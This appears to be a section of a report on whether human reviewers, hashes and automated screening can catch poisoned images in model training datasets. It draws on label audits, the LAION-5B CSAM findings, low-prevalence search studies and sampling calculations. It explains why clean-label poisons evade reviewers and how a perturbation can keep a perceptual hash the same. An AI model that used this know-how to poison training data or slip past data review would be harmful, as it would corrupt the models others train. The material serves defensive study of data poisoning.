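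People inspect every item in some benchmarks, which developers use to test models. For *OMIBench* (2026), a collection of olympiad problems with several images each, one annotator checked each problem and a second person audited it independently, at $5 per sample. For *Human-MME* (2025), experts accepted, corrected or discarded each picture that a model had annotated. At $5 per sample, checking a tuning set of 3,500 pictures would cost $17,500, and checking FineVision would cost $120 million. Developers can afford these checks for benchmarks because benchmarks are small, but a poison image in a benchmark has no effect unless a model also trains on it.

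### Faults that past reviews missed

Even small, heavily used datasets contain many errors that a label check should catch. Researchers have used ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs to compare image classifiers since 2012. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to pick out doubtful labels and showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five saw the labelled object. By this standard, 2,916 of the ImageNet labels, or about 6%, were wrong. Across ten common test sets of pictures, text and sound, they estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

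A later audit found twice as many errors in the same photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the whole set with help from models. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. That figure includes the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Part of the increase may come from their revised category definitions. The annotators also made mistakes. When GPT-4o disagreed with them on a set of difficult pictures, they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

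These audits show how annotators divide their attention, but they don't measure how well people spot perturbations, since a clean-label poison has a correct label. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, and the annotators zoomed in on things a few dozen pixels wide. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers instead asked only for objects that stand out on first viewing. That makes labels more consistent, but it discourages the close inspection that might reveal fine noise.

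The many accidental labeling errors also make deliberate ones harder to identify. In a dataset where 12% of labels are wrong, finding a wrong label is weak evidence of an attack.

Reviewers of LAION-5B missed the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 such images after examining only a subset of the files. It used hashing, which reduces each file to a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of known illegal images. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had acknowledged that their data might contain such material.

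Anyone who saw these images would have recognised the problem, so they remained in the dataset mainly because people looked at so few of the pictures. Later cleaning also relied on lists. 404 Media reported that LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and other partners, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found. Matching against a list can find known images, but it misses newly made poisoned images because they aren't listed yet. The cleaning also came after some people had already downloaded copies. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory urged anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned.

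A review can also go out of date before anyone trains on the dataset. LAION and similar projects publish links instead of pictures, so each user downloads the pictures again, and whoever controls a website can replace them in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 408 million pictures released in November 2021, with their own downloads from 2022. They found that 175 million pictures (43%) had changed by April and 183 million (45%) by August. They also looked for websites that had changed both pictures and owners, a possible sign of an attack, and found no malicious cases.

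### Missing what rarely appears

Most visibility experiments alter half or more of the images. In a real collection nearly all images are clean, and people miss things more often when they are rare. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, luggage X-rays, driving hazards and medical images. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training doesn't prevent it.

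Extremely rare targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity seems to change people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they said "present", but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The amount of evidence they needed rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between people. Small studies tended to report larger increases,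 so this average may be too high.

The shift was also larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Someone who keeps hearing that "absent" was correct comes to expect it. Dataset reviewers rarely get such feedback, and Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback may overstate the effect for many real searches. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline cases as targets when real targets became rare. A reviewer who sees almost no poisoned images might therefore start to suspect ordinary grain, which would increase false alarms rather than misses.

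The effect can still occur without feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls and never told them whether they were right. People missed more targets when 10% of the displays contained one than when 50% did. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about something else. Accuracy was lower when people's minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses.

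Mind wandering, which is different from fatigue, is likely to be a problem in any long, monotonous review. Reviewing 1,420 pictures at one second each would take only about 24 minutes.

### A sample of 100 images

Suppose a reviewer draws 100 images at random from a dataset in which 1.4% are poisons, the share in a Shadowcast training set with 50 poisons. The reviewer flags 39% of the poisons and 4.1% of the clean images, the rates at 8/255 in the Mechanical Turk study by Laidlaw and colleagues. The chances are then:

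sample contains a poison: 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

reviewer flags at least one poison: 1 − (1 − 0.014 × 0.39)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42%

share of flagged images that are poisons: (0.014 × 0.39) / (0.014 × 0.39 + 0.986 × 0.041) ≈ 12%

The reviewer has a 42% chance of catching a poison but would not know that they had caught one. The sample yields about 4.6 flagged images on average, of which about 0.5 are poisons, while a sample from a clean dataset yields 4.1. To tell these two rates apart with a 5% risk of wrongly calling a clean dataset poisoned and an 80% chance of detecting the poisoning, the reviewer would need to judge about 10,600 images. That is three times as many as the dataset contains, and it assumes that the reviewer knows the false-alarm rate for individual images exactly.

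The example also overstates how well a reviewer would do. The 39% hit rate comes from participants who saw the original and the altered image in turn, while a dataset reviewer usually has no original. The participants also saw altered images often, so they had no reason to become as cautious about reporting one as someone who finds almost none. If the rarity of altered images shifted the reviewer's cut-off for reporting them by as much as the rise in misses from 7% to 30% implies, and sensitivity stayed the same, the hit rate would fall from 39% to about 11% and the false-alarm rate from 4.1% to about 0.4%.

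| Source of the rates | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of flagging a poison in 100 images | Share of flagged images that are poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered image in turn | 39% | 4.1% | 42% | 12% |
| The same, with the shift for rare targets | 11% | 0.36% | 14% | 30% |
| Single images, M-Attack-V2 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 32% | 5% |
| Single images, bird photographs | 80% | 10% (assumed) | 68% | 10% |

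The cautious reviewer in the second row finds fewer poisoned images, but each image they flag deserves more attention. Even at the high hit rate for the bird photographs, about nine out of ten flagged images are clean.

Sampling becomes impractical at web scale. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, about one in 400,000, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A reviewer would need to draw about 1.2 million pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. With the rates in the first row, only about one in 43,000 flagged pictures would be poisoned.

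### Comparing copies

Reviewers have the best chance of seeing a faint change when they can compare an image with its original, and they can sometimes find another copy. Volkov and colleagues, for example, used a reverse image search to trace a photograph of a snake to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which established the species. They were trying to label the image, but the same kind of search could also find an unaltered version.

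Datasets often contain several copies of the same image. Wiedmann and colleagues used a program to group nearly identical images, and the experts for *Human-MME* chose among similar pictures partly by image quality. An expert who sees a clean and a speckled copy side by side should prefer the clean one, but nobody makes that comparison if software keeps whichever copy comes first.

Comparing two copies of a picture from the web produces a higher false-alarm rate than the 4.1% measured on identical pairs, because websites resize, crop and recompress pictures, so the copies are seldom identical. A reviewer who sees a difference still has to decide whether it came from compression or an attack, and which copy came first. Many pictures also have no second copy available for comparison.

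### Zoom and contrast enhancement

Based on contrast thresholds, enlarging a picture should make fine noise easier to see, but inspecting the enlarged picture takes time. Wiedmann and colleagues limit pictures to 2,048 pixels on the longer side, and a square picture of that size, enlarged to four times its width and height, would fill about 32 full-HD screens. A reviewer could save time by enlarging only plain areas such as sky.

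Contrast enhancement increases the differences between pixel values. If the reviewer's software stretches values around mid-grey by a factor of four, bars with values of 120 and 136 move to 96 and 160, and their contrast on the screen rises from 14% to about 51%. But it also stretches camera grain and compression marks by the same factor. Enhancement therefore helps when a pattern is too faint for the eye, but helps much less when the photograph's own noise hides it.

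Both aids would probably increase false alarms at first, because reviewers rarely see ordinary photographs enlarged or enhanced and may mistake normal grain for tampering. Practice on clean pictures viewed the same way should reduce these mistakes.

### Provenance records

A record of where each picture came from can reveal a replacement that no reviewer would see. Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers store a cryptographic hash of every picture, a code that changes completely if even one pixel value changes. A user's software can then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets they studied adopted hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the check to a popular download program.

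The check catches every replacement after publication, but it also rejects many harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues tested it on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes. The other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available pictures, would fail the check. The researchers had found no sign of an attack on this dataset, so nearly all of these failures would be false alarms.

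A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it rejects fewer harmless copies. But a poison image is also a slightly changed copy, and an attacker can design the perturbation to keep the hash the same. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the publisher collected it, because the stored hash was then computed from the poisoned picture. Broader records can't show that a source was clean either. *Apertus 1.5*, for example, has a published inventory that lists the exact version of each source dataset, the download script and the processing steps. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, the inventory shows which training stages used it.

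### Planted examples and second readers

Airport screeners regularly see fake weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether a similar method makes people better at finding rare targets. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the displays. The students found a larger share of the targets in these ordinary displays when 50 extra displays with known targets were added, either scattered or in a block where half the displays had a target. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

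When people searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. A dataset manager who planted pictures with fine speckle might therefore improve reviewers' detection of speckle but not of reflections or added logos. To choose useful examples, the manager would have to guess what the attacker had done.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the rare-target effect. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, and they also raised false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no more effective than a second reader.

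Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as mixed. Two reviewers judging independently at the Mechanical Turk rates would between them flag 63% of the poisons, compared with 39% for one reviewer, but they would also flag 8% of the clean images. Real reviewers would gain less, because both would tend to miss the same well-hidden perturbations.

### Screening before people look

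A program can examine every picture and pass only the doubtful ones to people. In the ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues, a program flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 photographs, so workers had 89% fewer to check. The workers confirmed 54% of the flags as errors, compared with 12% in the sampling example. But Volkov and colleagues had annotators check every photograph and found about twice as many errors, so the program probably missed many.

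The same program might flag some poisons, because it searches for pictures whose label differs from a classifier's prediction. If a poison shows a dog but has the features of a fish, a classifier with similar features would not predict "dog". But the audit's next step was to ask people whether they saw the labelled object, and they would see a dog and clear the picture. A reviewer looking for poisons should instead be suspicious of a picture when people agree with its label but the classifier predicts a different one.

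Many unpoisoned pictures also fit that description. Workers cleared 2,524 of the flagged ImageNet photographs, about 5% of the whole set. Northcutt and colleagues found that some of the cleared pictures across their datasets were simply unusual, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a plane. If 1.4% of the pictures in a dataset were poisoned, and the program flagged all of them along with 5% of the clean pictures, about a fifth of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

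Better screening methods exist for some attacks. LightShed detects Nightshade images well, but it was trained on Nightshade's output, and such training isn't possible for an unknown attack. GPT-4o detects images from some unrestricted attacks but misses most images from the subtlest one.

When a program screens the dataset first, poisons are no longer rare among the pictures a reviewer sees. Suppose the program flags 90% of poisons and 1% of clean pictures. From 50 poisons and 3,500 clean pictures, it would flag 45 poisons and 35 clean ones, so more than half of the pictures sent to the reviewer would be poisoned. But a reviewer who spots 39% of those poisons and returns everything else to the dataset would put back about 27 of the 45.

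Discarding all 80 flagged pictures unseen would remove more poisons but would also lose 1% of the clean data. Human review is worthwhile at this stage only if the clean pictures are hard to replace or the reviewer has better evidence than the program, such as an original. For LAION-5B, a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 58 million clean pictures. Viewing them for one second each without a break would take almost two years, so the dataset's users would have little choice but to discard all flagged pictures unseen.
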